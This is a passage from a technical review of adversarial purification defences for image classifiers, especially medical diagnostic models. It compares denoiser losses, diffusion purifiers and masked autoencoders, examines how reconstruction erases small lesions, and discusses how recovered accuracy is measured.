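The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), which Liao and colleagues proposed as the remedy, keeps the U-Net and changes the loss. The network's output is an estimate of the perturbation, d, which the purifier subtracts from the attacked image x′:

x̂ = x′ − d

If d is zero everywhere, the image is unchanged, so the network does not have to learn to reconstruct the whole image. This helps preserve accuracy on unattacked images. Trained on pixel loss, the U-Net lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.3%, while the narrow autoencoder lowered it to 58.3%.

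During training, the clean image x and the purified image x̂ both go through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The loss compares the results:

Pixel loss: ‖x̂ − x‖

Feature or logit loss: ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖

Label loss: −log p(y | x̂)

The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences, and fₗ is the classifier's output at layer l. The feature loss uses the last convolutional layer, and the logit loss uses the raw scores (logits) just before softmax. The label loss is cross-entropy, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer y. Training updates only the purifier's weights, but the gradient reaches them through the classifier, so the errors that the classifier amplifies most have the greatest influence on training.

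The table shows classification accuracy for Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network. The last column shows its accuracy against transfer attacks computed on a different network that was not used in training.

| Defence | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | Transfer, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Narrow autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
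| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| U-Net, label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 71.1% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

With the same U-Net, computing the loss on logits instead of pixels raised accuracy at ε = 16/255 from 13.8% to 69.2%. This is good evidence that the objective matters, at least for a network that can pass fine detail through. But none of these attacks was designed to account for the denoiser, and HGD later failed against attacks that were.

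The pixel loss does not distinguish errors that affect the diagnosis from those that don't. The logit loss ignores any change to the image that leaves the classifier's scores the same. Liao and colleagues found that images from a purifier trained with the logit loss contained more pixel noise than the attacked images. The purifier tended to subtract more than the perturbation and to add changes that made the image easier to classify. A hospital using such a purifier should therefore give the radiologist the original image and keep the purified one for the classifier.

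With a logit or feature loss, the purifier also learns the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses a pneumonia on the clean X-ray, the purifier learns to reproduce the same wrong scores. The label loss avoids this but requires a correct diagnosis for every training image. It also lowered accuracy on clean images more than the other two classifier-based losses did. At ε = 4/255, accuracy with the label loss was slightly higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which may mean the perturbations carried some information about the correct label.

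A purifier trained with one classifier can protect another. Liao and colleagues put a purifier guided by Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. At ε = 16/255, accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for a purifier guided by the ResNet and 38.4% with no purifier. They also trained a purifier on 750 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy at the same ε was 65.7%, up from 15.3%, so the purifier had learned more than what the training classes look like.

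HGD also won the defence track of a 2017 competition, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes. The organisers tested 107 teams' defences against other teams' attacks. The winning entry used the feature loss, with a separate purifier for each of four classifiers, and averaged the classifiers' scores. All of this work used everyday photographs, but researchers have since tried HGD on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients.

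### Mixed losses and borrowed teachers

A purifier can use features without using the target classifier. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, compared the clean and rebuilt images inside VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and added the pixel error:

L = w₀‖x̂ − x‖² + w₁‖F₁(x̂) − F₁(x)‖² + w₂‖F₂(x̂) − F₂(x)‖² + w₃‖F₃(x̂) − F₃(x)‖²

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are feature maps from three depths of VGG-16. Each weight w is about one divided by the number of values in its term, so that large maps do not dominate small ones. The pixel term keeps the picture recognisable, and the feature terms penalise errors that grow in a deep network. But VGG-16 may be insensitive to an error that the diagnostic classifier amplifies, and this loss would then penalise that error only slightly.

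On handwritten digits at ε = 0.2, the classifier reached 83.0% accuracy under PGD with this purifier and 83.3% with HGD. On greyscale CIFAR-10, it reached 38.5% and 42.2%, respectively. The borrowed features therefore did nearly as well as the classifier's own. Sivamani's accuracies for the unprotected classifier are less reliable, because they are identical for the two datasets (22.1% under FGSM and 16.1% under PGD), which looks like a copying error.

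Koo, Chae and Lee (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Distillation-Based Purification*, addressed the loss of image content with distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of others (the teachers). Both teachers were autoencoders with the same U-Net-like structure. One learned to copy clean images. The other learned to turn PGD-attacked images back into clean ones, with an extra loss term that pushed the classifier's output on the purified image away from its output on the attacked one. The student received attacked images, and its loss gave equal weight to two parts:

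L = 0.5 × (pixel error against the clean image) + 0.5 × (average difference from the two teachers' outputs)

One teacher is meant to teach the student to restore detail, and the other to remove perturbations. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier scored 89.46% on clean images, its accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 was 34.16% with a purifier trained without teachers. It was 35.46% with only the adversarially trained teacher, 35.77% with only the normally trained one and 40.20% with both. The teachers evidently contributed different things, but even with both, the classifier lost more than half of its clean-image accuracy.

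Koo and colleagues' results do not establish their claim that their purifier prevents a loss of accuracy on original images. They list the same 89.46% accuracy for their purifier and two competing ones. That is the accuracy of the classifier alone, so how much accuracy is lost in reconstruction remains unknown.

### Denoising inside the classifier

A purifier placed in front of the classifier has to output a complete image, so any mistake it makes becomes a new disturbance in the classifier's input. In *Improving Robustness of Medical Image Diagnosis with Denoising Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2019) argued that an autoencoder can alter fine detail in normal regions, and that the classifier may then amplify these changes as it amplifies an attack. They reported seeing this in their experiments.

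Their alternative gives the classifier and the autoencoder the same early and middle layers. A decoder attached to those layers tries to rebuild the clean image, so the layers have to learn features from which it can do so even when the input is noisy. The classifier continues from the same features to a diagnosis and never receives a rebuilt image. The training loss is

L = L_c + λₙLₙ + λₐLₐ

L_c is the usual classification loss, computed on clean and noisy images. Lₙ is the difference between the final convolutional features of a clean image and those of a noisy copy. Lₐ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The noise is uniform and random, so training requires no attacked images. Xue and colleagues reasoned that if many random neighbours of an image produce the same features, an attacked neighbour is more likely to produce them too. This is plausible but far from guaranteed, because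 random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose.

They tested the method on two medical tasks:

- Skin images in four diagnostic classes, from the ISIC 2018 collection. They left out three classes with too few images and used 1,500 of the 6,705 images of ordinary moles, to make the classes less unequal.
- Chest X-rays in three classes, with 21,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing.

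The attacks were FGSM, its iterated version and Carlini and Wagner's method, mostly as transfer attacks computed on a ResNet-18. On both tasks, the feature term and the embedded autoencoder each made the classifier more robust, and the two together worked best. For skin images, Xue and colleagues set the weights to λₙ = 1 and λₐ = 10, because values ten times as large lowered accuracy on clean images. Adding their method to a classifier protected by HGD or *MagNet*'s reformer also worked better than either defence alone, so a hospital could use it with either one.

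Other designs put filters between the classifier's layers instead of using a decoder. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* adds blocks that smooth the feature maps, for example by averaging similar regions, and these help most when combined with adversarial training. *Robust convolutional neural networks against adversarial attacks on medical images* (2022) applies a related idea, sparsity denoising, to two kinds of medical image and reports keeping "as much as over 90%" of the original performance, wording that suggests a best case.

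### One code for the picture and the diagnosis

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, went further and had the classifier read the autoencoder's code directly. They used a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a range of codes, and trained the encoder, decoder and classifier together:

L = reconstruction error + penalty on the range of codes + 8 × classification loss

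The aim is for the reconstructed image to match the predicted label. If an attack shifts the latent code of a handwritten 7 so that the classifier labels it a 2, the decoder should produce an image that resembles a 2. That image differs visibly from the input, and the large reconstruction error reveals the attack.

Purification uses this error to search for a small correction to the attacked image that lowers the autoencoder's loss. The search takes 32 steps, each following the sign of the gradient, and never changes a pixel by more than 8/255 in total. It is much like PGD run in reverse, except that it doesn't require the correct label.

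Yang and colleagues also trained a version with plain reconstruction error instead of the variational loss. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, purification raised that version's accuracy under PGD from 0% to only 11.65%, compared with a rise from 17.82% to 57.21% with the variational loss. On simpler images such as digits, attacks on the plain version did not produce abnormal reconstructions, so the search had little error to correct. Connecting a classifier to an autoencoder is apparently not enough for purification to work if an attack can change the label without changing the reconstruction.

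Purification considerably lowered accuracy on unattacked images, from 91.82% to 77.97% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.37% to 42.96% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Yang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 drop to the small number of training images, 500 per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, which makes it harder to learn what each class looks like. When the task was to tell men from women in photographs of faces, accuracy fell only from 97.78% to 96.81%. Many diagnostic tasks also have only two classes, but a rare disease may have far fewer than 500 training images. Yang and colleagues suggest purifying an image only after a detector has flagged it, which would make the system depend on the detector.

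### How diffusion purification differs

Diffusion purification removes a perturbation by first burying it in random noise. The purifier computes

xₜ = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from 1 (no noise) towards 0 (nothing but noise) as the process continues. It stops early, while the main shapes are still recognisable. A network trained to predict the noise in clean images then removes it in many small steps. Suppose pixels run from −1 to 1 and a is 0.9. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the size of a perturbation of eight grey levels. The perturbation's pattern is largely lost, but so is any equally faint detail in the image, and the network fills the gaps with what was typical of its training images. Training requires neither attacked images nor the classifier. How well the method withstands an attacker who knows about it is a separate question.

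Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, measured how much diffusion purification changes image content. On ImageNet, images from DiffPure, a widely used diffusion purifier, had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13 grey levels per pixel. The attackers in their experiments could change each pixel by at most four or eight grey levels. The structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.73. DiffPure visibly altered the textures of a kiwi, a slice of bread and a strawberry. Two other diffusion methods, ScoreOpt and MimicDiffusion, scored lower on both measures.

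Chen and Lu trace part of the problem to a mismatch in training. Developers usually train classifiers on images with altered colours and angles so that they cope with variety, but train diffusion models on natural-looking images. A diffusion purifier therefore makes an unusual image look more like its own training images, even when the classifier would have recognised it unchanged. When Chen and Lu shifted the colours of ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell about twice as much with diffusion purifiers as with their own method. The same might happen with medical images from a new scanner, but they did not test any medical images.

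Their own purifier is a masked autoencoder. During training it receives an attacked image with half of its small patches hidden, and it has to return the whole clean image. With M marking the visible patches, xₐ the attacked image and P the purifier, the loss is

L = ‖M·x − M·P(M·xₐ)‖ + ‖(1 − M)·x − (1 − M)·P(M·xₐ)‖

The first term trains the purifier to remove the perturbation from the visible patches, and the second trains it to fill in the hidden ones. After training, the purifier receives the whole image. On ImageNet, the structural similarity was 0.93 and the typical pixel error was about five grey levels.

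On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, this purifier kept 77.97% accuracy on unattacked images and 73.94% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. DiffPure kept 70.01% and 67.11%, according to figures Chen and Lu took from earlier publications. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, DiffPure did slightly better under PGD (87.12% against 86.19%) but worse on unattacked images (88.62% against 92.31%). All the attacks in Chen and Lu's own experiments were defence-unaware, so the results are only limited evidence against diffusion.

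This loss compares only pixels and does not involve the classifier, so the result complicates the conclusion drawn from HGD. Pixel loss failed badly with Liao and colleagues' U-Net, which could pass its input almost unchanged to its output. Hiding half the image prevents this copying during training, which may be why the same kind of loss works better here. The two experiments also differ in network, attack and classifier, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

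Chen and Lu also suggest why some purifiers do better on attacked images than on clean ones, as theirs did on CIFAR-100 (76.22% under AutoAttack, 73.67% without an attack). A clean image and its attacked version are almost identical, so a purifier trained only on attacked images makes nearly the same correction to both, subtracting a perturbation that the clean image doesn't contain. To estimate the damage, they subtracted PGD perturbations from clean CIFAR-10 images. An undefended classifier scored 89.94% on the results, compared with 95.16% on ideally purified attacked images.

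### What each design costs

The designs differ in what a hospital or developer must have before training starts, and in how long each image takes afterwards.

| Design | Needs the classifier's weights | Needs attacked training images | Retrains the classifier | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with pixel loss | No | Yes | No | One pass |
| HGD | Yes, or those of a similar model | Yes | No | One pass |
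| Sivamani's mixed loss | No | Yes | No | One pass |
| Koo and colleagues' distillation | Yes, for one teacher | Yes | No | One pass |
| Xue and colleagues' embedded autoencoder | Yes | No | Yes | Almost none |
| Yang and colleagues' joint model | Replaces the classifier | No | Yes | 32 search steps |
| Diffusion | No | No | No | Many passes |
| Chen and Lu's masked autoencoder | No | Yes | No | One pass |

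(Where the table says that a design does not need the weights, the developer can compute attacked training images on a surrogate.)

Training a purifier on attacked images takes fairly little data and computation. Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked images from 30,000 photographs and trained for at most 30 passes through the set, on six graphics processors. The adversarially trained classifier they compared with had needed 1.2 million photographs and about 200 passes. The larger drawback is that the purifier depends on the attacks chosen for training, and they acknowledge that HGD's ability to denoise depends on how representative its training set is.

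Designs that avoid training on attacked images need more computation elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' search took 17.65 seconds for a batch of 256 small images, or about 0.07 seconds each, which they estimate is roughly 100 times as long as ordinary classification. That delay would hardly matter for a single X-ray, but diagnostic images are much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels. Diffusion needs a model trained on the right kind of image, and Chen and Lu note that training one from scratch is expensive, especially for small or varied datasets. Using a model trained on other images can reduce accuracy. When they used a CIFAR-10 diffusion model to purify CIFAR-100 images, DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 61.19% to 40.00%, while that of their masked autoencoder fell from 76.22% to 68.75%.

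## What diagnostic detail does reconstruction lose?

Purification can remove diagnostic detail from an image. Stronger compression or smoothing removes more of a perturbation but also more of the image's fine structure, and some diseases show only in that structure. Such details include microcalcifications (specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer), small lung nodules, the faint opacities of early pneumonia, and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the retinal blood vessels of diabetic patients).

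### Why small findings go first

A simple purifier replaces each pixel with the average of the square around it. Suppose a perturbation shifts every pixel up or down at random by 8/255. The image contains a calcification one pixel wide and 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, and a nodule 6 pixels wide and 0.1 brighter. The table shows the typical size of the perturbation and the contrast at the centre of each finding.

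| | Original | 3 by 3 average | 7 by 7 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Calcification | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.006 |
| Nodule | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.073 |

Averaging helps the nodule stand out because it weakens the perturbation more than the nodule. It has the opposite effect on the calcification, which starts almost ten times as strong as the perturbation and ends only about 1.4 times as strong. Real FGSM and PGD perturbations are not random, and any smooth parts survive averaging better than random noise does.

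An autoencoder can learn to keep a speck and discard noise, but only if losing the speck noticeably raises the training loss. With mean squared error it hardly does. Erasing a nodule of 6 by 6 pixels and contrast 0.1 from a 224 by 224 image adds

36 × 0.1² / 50,176 ≈ 0.000007

to the loss. Leaving a perturbation of 2/255 in place adds almost nine times as much. A purifier that removed both the perturbation and the nodule would therefore have a lower loss than one that kept both. If only one training image in a hundred contains such a nodule, erasing all of them adds just 0.00000007 to the average loss.

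Minimizing squared error also fades uncertain findings. The reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the input, weighted by their probability. If the input leaves a 10% chance that the nodule is real, that average shows the nodule at a contrast of 0.01, or two to three grey levels.

### What processing can and cannot add

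A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what any purifier can do. If D is the disease, X the image the purifier receives and X̂ the rebuilt image, then

I(D; X̂) ≤ I(D; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much an image reduces uncertainty about the disease. The purifier sees only the image, so it cannot add information about the patient. Training on a million X-rays can teach it what lungs usually look like, but not whether this patient has a nodule that the image no longer shows.

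The inequality applies to an ideal observer, which uses all the information in an image. Real classifiers don't use all of it, so processing an image can make them more accurate. Suppose a crude classifier reports a nodule whenever any pixel exceeds 0.7. Noise will constantly trigger false positives, and averaging the image first will make the classifier more accurate. An ideal observer would gain nothing from the averaging, because it could already allow for the noise.

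An attacked X-ray usually still shows the disease, as a radiologist could confirm, but the classifier can no longer use that information. Purification relies on this gap between what the image contains and what the classifier can use. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) describes a measure of how much information a given class of observers can use. A purifier can increase this usable information when it rebuilds an image, even though the total information can only stay the same or fall.

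### Cleaner images, worse detection

Imaging scientists study this kind of loss with signal-detection tasks, in which an observer, often a computer program, decides whether an image contains a faint spot. In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021), Li, Zhou and colleagues simulated nuclear medicine scans with a random lumpy background and heavy noise, half of which contained a spot of known shape at a known place. They trained denoising networks of 3 to 13 layers on 20,000 of these images and tested five observers on another 20,000, before and after denoising.

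All five observers detected the spot less well in the denoised images than in the noisy ones, even though denoising greatly improved the usual measures of image quality. A 13-layer network trained on mean squared error reduced the typical pixel error from 75.4 to 11.5 and raised structural similarity from 0.37 to 0.95. For the strongest observers, which use the statistical pattern of the noise, detection got worse as the denoiser got deeper, while the pixel measures improved.

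In a companion experiment with purely linear denoisers, a strong linear observer had an AUROC of 0.638 on the noisy images. The AUROC was unchanged after a 3-layer denoiser but fell to 0.628 after 9 layers and 0.616 after 15, with a standard error of 0.003. The deepest network removed about a sixth of the observer's advantage over guessing. The loss occurred almost entirely in the last layer, where the network combines 32 feature maps into one image. If nonlinear purifiers behave similarly, this favours designs like Xue and colleagues' embedded autoencoder, in which the classifier does not need the reconstructed image.

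When Li, Zhou and colleagues varied the spot's width, detection of the smallest spots fell fastest as they added network layers, while detection of the largest did not fall significantly. Their explanation, similar to the reasoning in the nodule calculation, was that a loss function that treats all pixels equally gives a large signal more weight than a small one.

They also found an exception, allowed by the data-processing inequality, in which a shallow neural network used as the observer did better on images from a three-layer denoiser than on the noisy originals. The benefit disappeared when either the denoiser or the observer was deeper. Diagnostic networks are deep, but they are very poor observers under attack, so these results do not settle how much they would gain from denoising. The simulated noise was also random rather than adversarial.

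Results on real scans are more mixed. Sereda and Jha (2026), in *One Step Is Optimal*, inserted artificial round lesions into low-dose CT scans at contrasts of 40, 80 and 160 Hounsfield units, which measure CT density. They measured detectability as the gap between an observer program's average scores with and without a lesion, in standard deviations. The best denoisers cut pixel error by more than a third, but at 160 units detectability fell in all 27 runs, by 7 to 8% on average. At 40 and 80 units, the average change was under 3% in either direction.

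This loss is less serious than it sounds. Detectability at 160 units fell 8% from 6.06, but the AUROC stayed above 0.9999 if the scores are normally distributed. An observer could easily miss the lesions at 40 units, which had a detectability of 1.51 (an AUROC of about 0.86), but denoising did not make them harder to detect. Sereda and Jha also found no clear increase in false lesion-like signals, although they tested only one kind of lesion and no human readers.

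In lung cancer screening, the effect of denoising depended on the type of nodule. Chen, Liu and Yang, in *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT*, tested seven denoisers and found that they made Lung-RADS categories, which guide follow-up, more accurate for solid nodules. Subsolid nodules, which are hazier and fainter, remained more vulnerable to noise and to errors introduced by denoising.

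Doctors may not notice whether a cleaner image helps them diagnose. In *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography*, three readers looking for clots in deep veins all rated the deep-learning images as better overall, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy with older methods. One reader's AUROC was 0.724 with deep learning and 0.772 with one of the older methods.

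### Rebuilt mammograms and an unchanged classifier

Bertrand and Cardei (2026), in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, tested reconstruction under conditions closer to those of a purifier. They reconstructed 520 close-up crops of breast lesions and gave them to classifiers trained on the originals, without retraining the classifiers. Two of the three reconstruction models were autoencoders with a U-Net-style skip connection. The third was a diffusion model run at seven strengths. Higher strengths add more noise, so the model regenerates more detail. The table gives results for telling benign from malignant lesions.

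| Reconstruction | Structural similarity | Change in AUROC | Diagnoses changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, continuous code | 0.989 | +0.004 | 11.2% |
| Autoencoder, discrete code | 0.980 | −0.001 | 13.5% |
| Diffusion, strength 0.05 | 0.866 | +0.004 | 26.5% |
| Diffusion, strength 0.20 | 0.591 | −0.062 | 34.0% |
| Diffusion, strength 0.50 | 0.408 | −0.227 | 39.6% |
| Diffusion, strength 0.70 | 0.342 | −0.292 | 46.5% |

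(For strength 0.50, they also report a change of −0.253.)

The autoencoders preserved the classifier's ability to rank malignant lesions above benign ones because they returned almost the same image. They may therefore also preserve most of an adversarial perturbation, but Bertrand and Cardei did not test any attacks. Diffusion at higher strengths would mask more of a perturbation, but it also destroyed much of the diagnostic information. At strength 0.50, AUROC for masses fell from 0.802 to 0.461, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

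Diagnoses for individual patients can also change while the AUROC stays the same. Even the more faithful autoencoder reversed the diagnosis for about one lesion in nine, mostly in borderline cases. These results may also overstate clinical performance, because every reconstructor received the image along with the lesion's correct label, which a purifier in a clinic would not have.

Diffusion reduced AUROC less for calcifications (by 0.158) than for masses (by 0.341), which seems to contradict the idea that reconstruction removes small findings first. But the calcification classifier started at only 0.674, so its AUROC could fall less far. Calcifications also take up more of a close-up crop than of a whole mammogram.

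### Lesions that appear or disappear

Sharp reconstructions can also be wrong. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training rewards the first network for producing images that look typical of the real collection. If that collection contains few tumours, removing a tumour can make an image look more typical.

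Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this with brain MRI in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained networks to convert FLAIR scans into T1 scans, using simulated images from a public collection. They varied the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0 to 100% in eleven steps and trained three kinds of model at each step. They then converted 300 new images, 53% of which had tumours, and used a separate classifier to count the tumours in the results.

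The mix of healthy and tumour images used in training most affected CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images. The more tumours its T1 training images contained, the more appeared in the converted images. It removed tumours when trained only on healthy T1 images and added them to healthy brains when trained only on images with tumours. A GAN trained on matched pairs gave steadier diagnoses, though its pixel error still varied with the training mix. A model trained only to minimise absolute pixel error was the least biased, but it failed on tumours when its training images contained none.

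The experiment was deliberately extreme, and the classifier used for the counting was only 80% accurate. An autoencoder trained on matched pairs with a pixel loss most resembles the least biased of the three models. The risk grows if developers add a GAN loss to sharpen blurred output, as Bertrand and Cardei did with their autoencoders. Even without a GAN loss, a purifier trained mostly on images of healthy patients has few examples from which to learn how to reconstruct the signs of a rare disease. Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret such converted images directly, but did not object to using them as extra training data.

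### When the perturbation is on the lesion

FGSM and PGD spread their changes across the whole image, so a purifier could in principle clean the background thoroughly and treat the lesion more gently. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that would defeat this strategy. One network outlines the lesion, and a second generates a perturbation that the attacker adds only inside the outline. The second network is trained on a surrogate classifier to raise the classification loss and shift the regions the classifier relies on. Another training term preserves local texture to make the changes harder to see.

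They tested the attack by transferring it between four standard networks, and against the four combined. On skin images with seven diagnoses, it succeeded in about 55% of attempts on average, compared with 23% for PGD. On retinal images with five grades of diabetic eye disease, the figures were 90% and 79%. When they reduced the skin task to benign or malignant, the attack succeeded 37% of the time, less than two percentage points ahead of the best competing attack.

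The size of the perturbation is uncertain because Li, Huang and colleagues give its limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. They also trained the outlining network on skin lesions, so it may not outline retinal lesions accurately. They did not test the attack against a purifier.

If a 36-pixel nodule is 0.1 brighter than its surroundings and the perturbation limit ε is 0.1, an attacker can subtract 0.1 from those pixels and leave an image of a healthy lung. The information about the nodule is then gone, and by the data-processing inequality no purifier can recover it. For an opacity with a contrast of 0.03, an ε of 8/255 is enough. If ε is smaller than the contrast, some of the lesion remains, but the purifier has to separate it from the perturbation in the same few pixels. Heavy smoothing may erase the lesion, while leaving the pixels alone may let the attack succeed.

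### Do the usual remedies work?

**Skip connections** probably helped Bertrand and Cardei's autoencoders reproduce images so faithfully, but they can also let perturbations through, as in Liao and colleagues' U-Net. They don't guarantee that a denoiser keeps diagnostic detail, either. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested a denoiser with skip connections and a loss based on a pretrained network's features, and it also lowered detection.

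**Lesion-weighted losses** make errors on diseased areas count for more. If each of the nodule's 36 pixels counts 100 times, erasing it adds about 0.0007 to the loss, as much as an error of nearly seven grey levels in every pixel of the image. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests an extra reconstruction loss of this kind for annotated areas. Someone has to outline the lesions in the training images, and the extra weight doesn't help with diseases that nobody outlined. If training uses only clean images, the weighting also trains the purifier to copy lesion areas faithfully, including any perturbation an attack like LatAtk puts there. Training on attacked images could counter this, at least for similar attacks.

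A related approach adds the detection task to the objective. *Task-based Regularization in Penalized Least-Squares for Binary Signal Detection Tasks* (2025) reports that this can be highly effective at preserving the information needed to detect a signal, but the study was preliminary and used only a linear observer.

Adapting the autoencoder to the type of image also helps. In *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025), nine-class tissue classification scored 96.3% on the original images and 94.4% on images rebuilt by a general-purpose autoencoder. Fine-tuning the autoencoder raised the score on rebuilt images to 95.7%. The loss could be larger for tasks such as detecting microcalcifications, which may depend more on a few isolated pixels than identifying tissue type does.

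**Retraining the classifier** lets it adjust to the blur and other artefacts of rebuilt images, but cannot restore detail missing from the code. In *MedVAE*, Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on more than a million medical images, then trained new classifiers directly on the codes. Their results are relevant to rebuilt images too, because a decoder cannot add information that the code lacks. In the table, which gives AUROC, KL-VAE is an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs.

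| Input to the classifier | Breast calcification | Wrist fracture | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.624 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| MedVAE, 3 numbers per 16 pixels | 0.617 | 0.706 | 0.821 |
| MedVAE, 1 number per 16 pixels | 0.639 | 0.703 | 0.846 |
| MedVAE, 1 number per 64 pixels | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.735 |
| KL-VAE, 3 numbers per 16 pixels | 0.591 | 0.645 | 0.743 |

With moderate compression, the retrained classifiers did as well as before on bone age and about as well on calcifications, but worse on wrist fractures. Stronger compression reduced performance on all three tasks. Some codes gave better results than the original images, which is possible only because the classifiers trained on the originals did not use all the information in them. The baseline AUROC for calcifications was a poor 0.624, so those results are weak evidence of what a good mammography system would lose.

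Pixel accuracy was again a poor predictor of classifier performance. Around wrist fractures, KL-VAE reproduced the original images more closely than the MedVAE with one number per 16 pixels (a signal-to-noise ratio of 36.6 decibels, compared with 32.0), but the fracture classifier that used KL-VAE's codes performed worse. KL-VAE's codes may have held the information in a form the classifier could not easily use.

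Varma and colleagues also showed three radiologists 50 chest X-rays with fractures, each beside a rebuilt version. On a scale from −2 to 2, the radiologists rated MedVAE 2.8 points higher than ordinary shrinking and enlarging for preserving diagnostic features. They were comparing each rebuilt image with its original, which is easier than finding a fracture in a rebuilt image alone.

Retraining is not an option for a commercial classifier that the hospital cannot change. Where retraining is possible, it makes lost diagnostic information harder to detect, because the classifier can learn to compensate for artefacts. Bertrand and Cardei therefore kept their classifiers fixed.

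## How should recovery of accuracy be measured?

A purifier can correct diagnoses that an attack made wrong, but it can also change right diagnoses to wrong ones. To measure both effects, researchers have to run the classifier on unattacked and attacked versions of the same patients' images, each with and without the purifier.

### The four accuracies

The table names the four results. The percentages come from Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, under a PGD attack that did not account for the purifier.

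| | Without the purifier | With the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked images | Clean accuracy: 89.2% | Clean accuracy minus reconstruction cost: 63.5% |
| Attacked images | Attacked accuracy: 10.4% | Purified accuracy: 62.8% |

The reconstruction cost is the accuracy lost when unattacked images go through the purifier, here 25.7 percentage points. The recovery fraction is the share of the accuracy lost to the attack that purification restores:

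recovery fraction = (purified − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

Here the recovered fraction is (62.8 − 10.4) / (89.2 − 10.4), or 66%. If the purifier had removed the perturbation perfectly, accuracy on attacked images would have matched the 63.5% for purified unattacked images, and the fraction would have been only 67%. The accuracy lost to reconstruction therefore limits how much a purifier can recover.

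The fraction also depends on how much damage the attack did. Suppose a weaker attack had left the classifier at 50% and purification had again brought it to 62.8%. The recovery fraction would be 33%, although the final accuracy is the same. Researchers can therefore report a higher fraction by choosing an attack that lowers accuracy more when no purifier is used. If the attack barely lowers accuracy, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction is meaningless.

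The reconstruction cost matters because the purifier processes every image, and most images in a hospital have not been attacked. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, point out that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very rare and the errors they cause are not costly. A purifier increases the total number of correct answers only if the share of attacked images exceeds

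cost / (cost + gain)

where the gain is purified minus attacked accuracy. With Li and colleagues' figures, a third of all images would have to be attacked. If the cost were one point and the gain stayed the same, 2% would be enough. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they may not be if an attacker chooses the patient.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, include the same trade-off in the training objective for purifiers. They add the classifier's loss on purified attacked images to λ times its loss on purified clean images. A developer who expects few attacks would choose a large λ.

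### What "accuracy improved by 16%" can mean

A rise from 50% to 58% is 8 percentage points, but also a 16% increase, because 8 is 16% of 50. "Improved by 16%" may therefore mean a relative increase or a rise of 16 percentage points. Even when the unit is clear, the improvement alone is a poor measure of how well the defence worked, as three invented results show.

| Clean | Attacked | Purified | Rise in points | Rise in percent | Recovery fraction |
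|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 80% | 96% | 16 | 20% | 100% |
| 96% | 10% | 26% | 16 | 160% | 19% |
| 96% | 50% | 58% | 8 | 16% | 17% |

An improvement of 16 points can mean complete recovery or a classifier that is still wrong about three patients in four.

### Which patients get the wrong diagnosis

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm, while sensitivity and specificity measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the classifier identifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy.

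| | Clean | Attacked | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients identified | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy patients identified | 90 | 20 | 96 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 20% | 78% |

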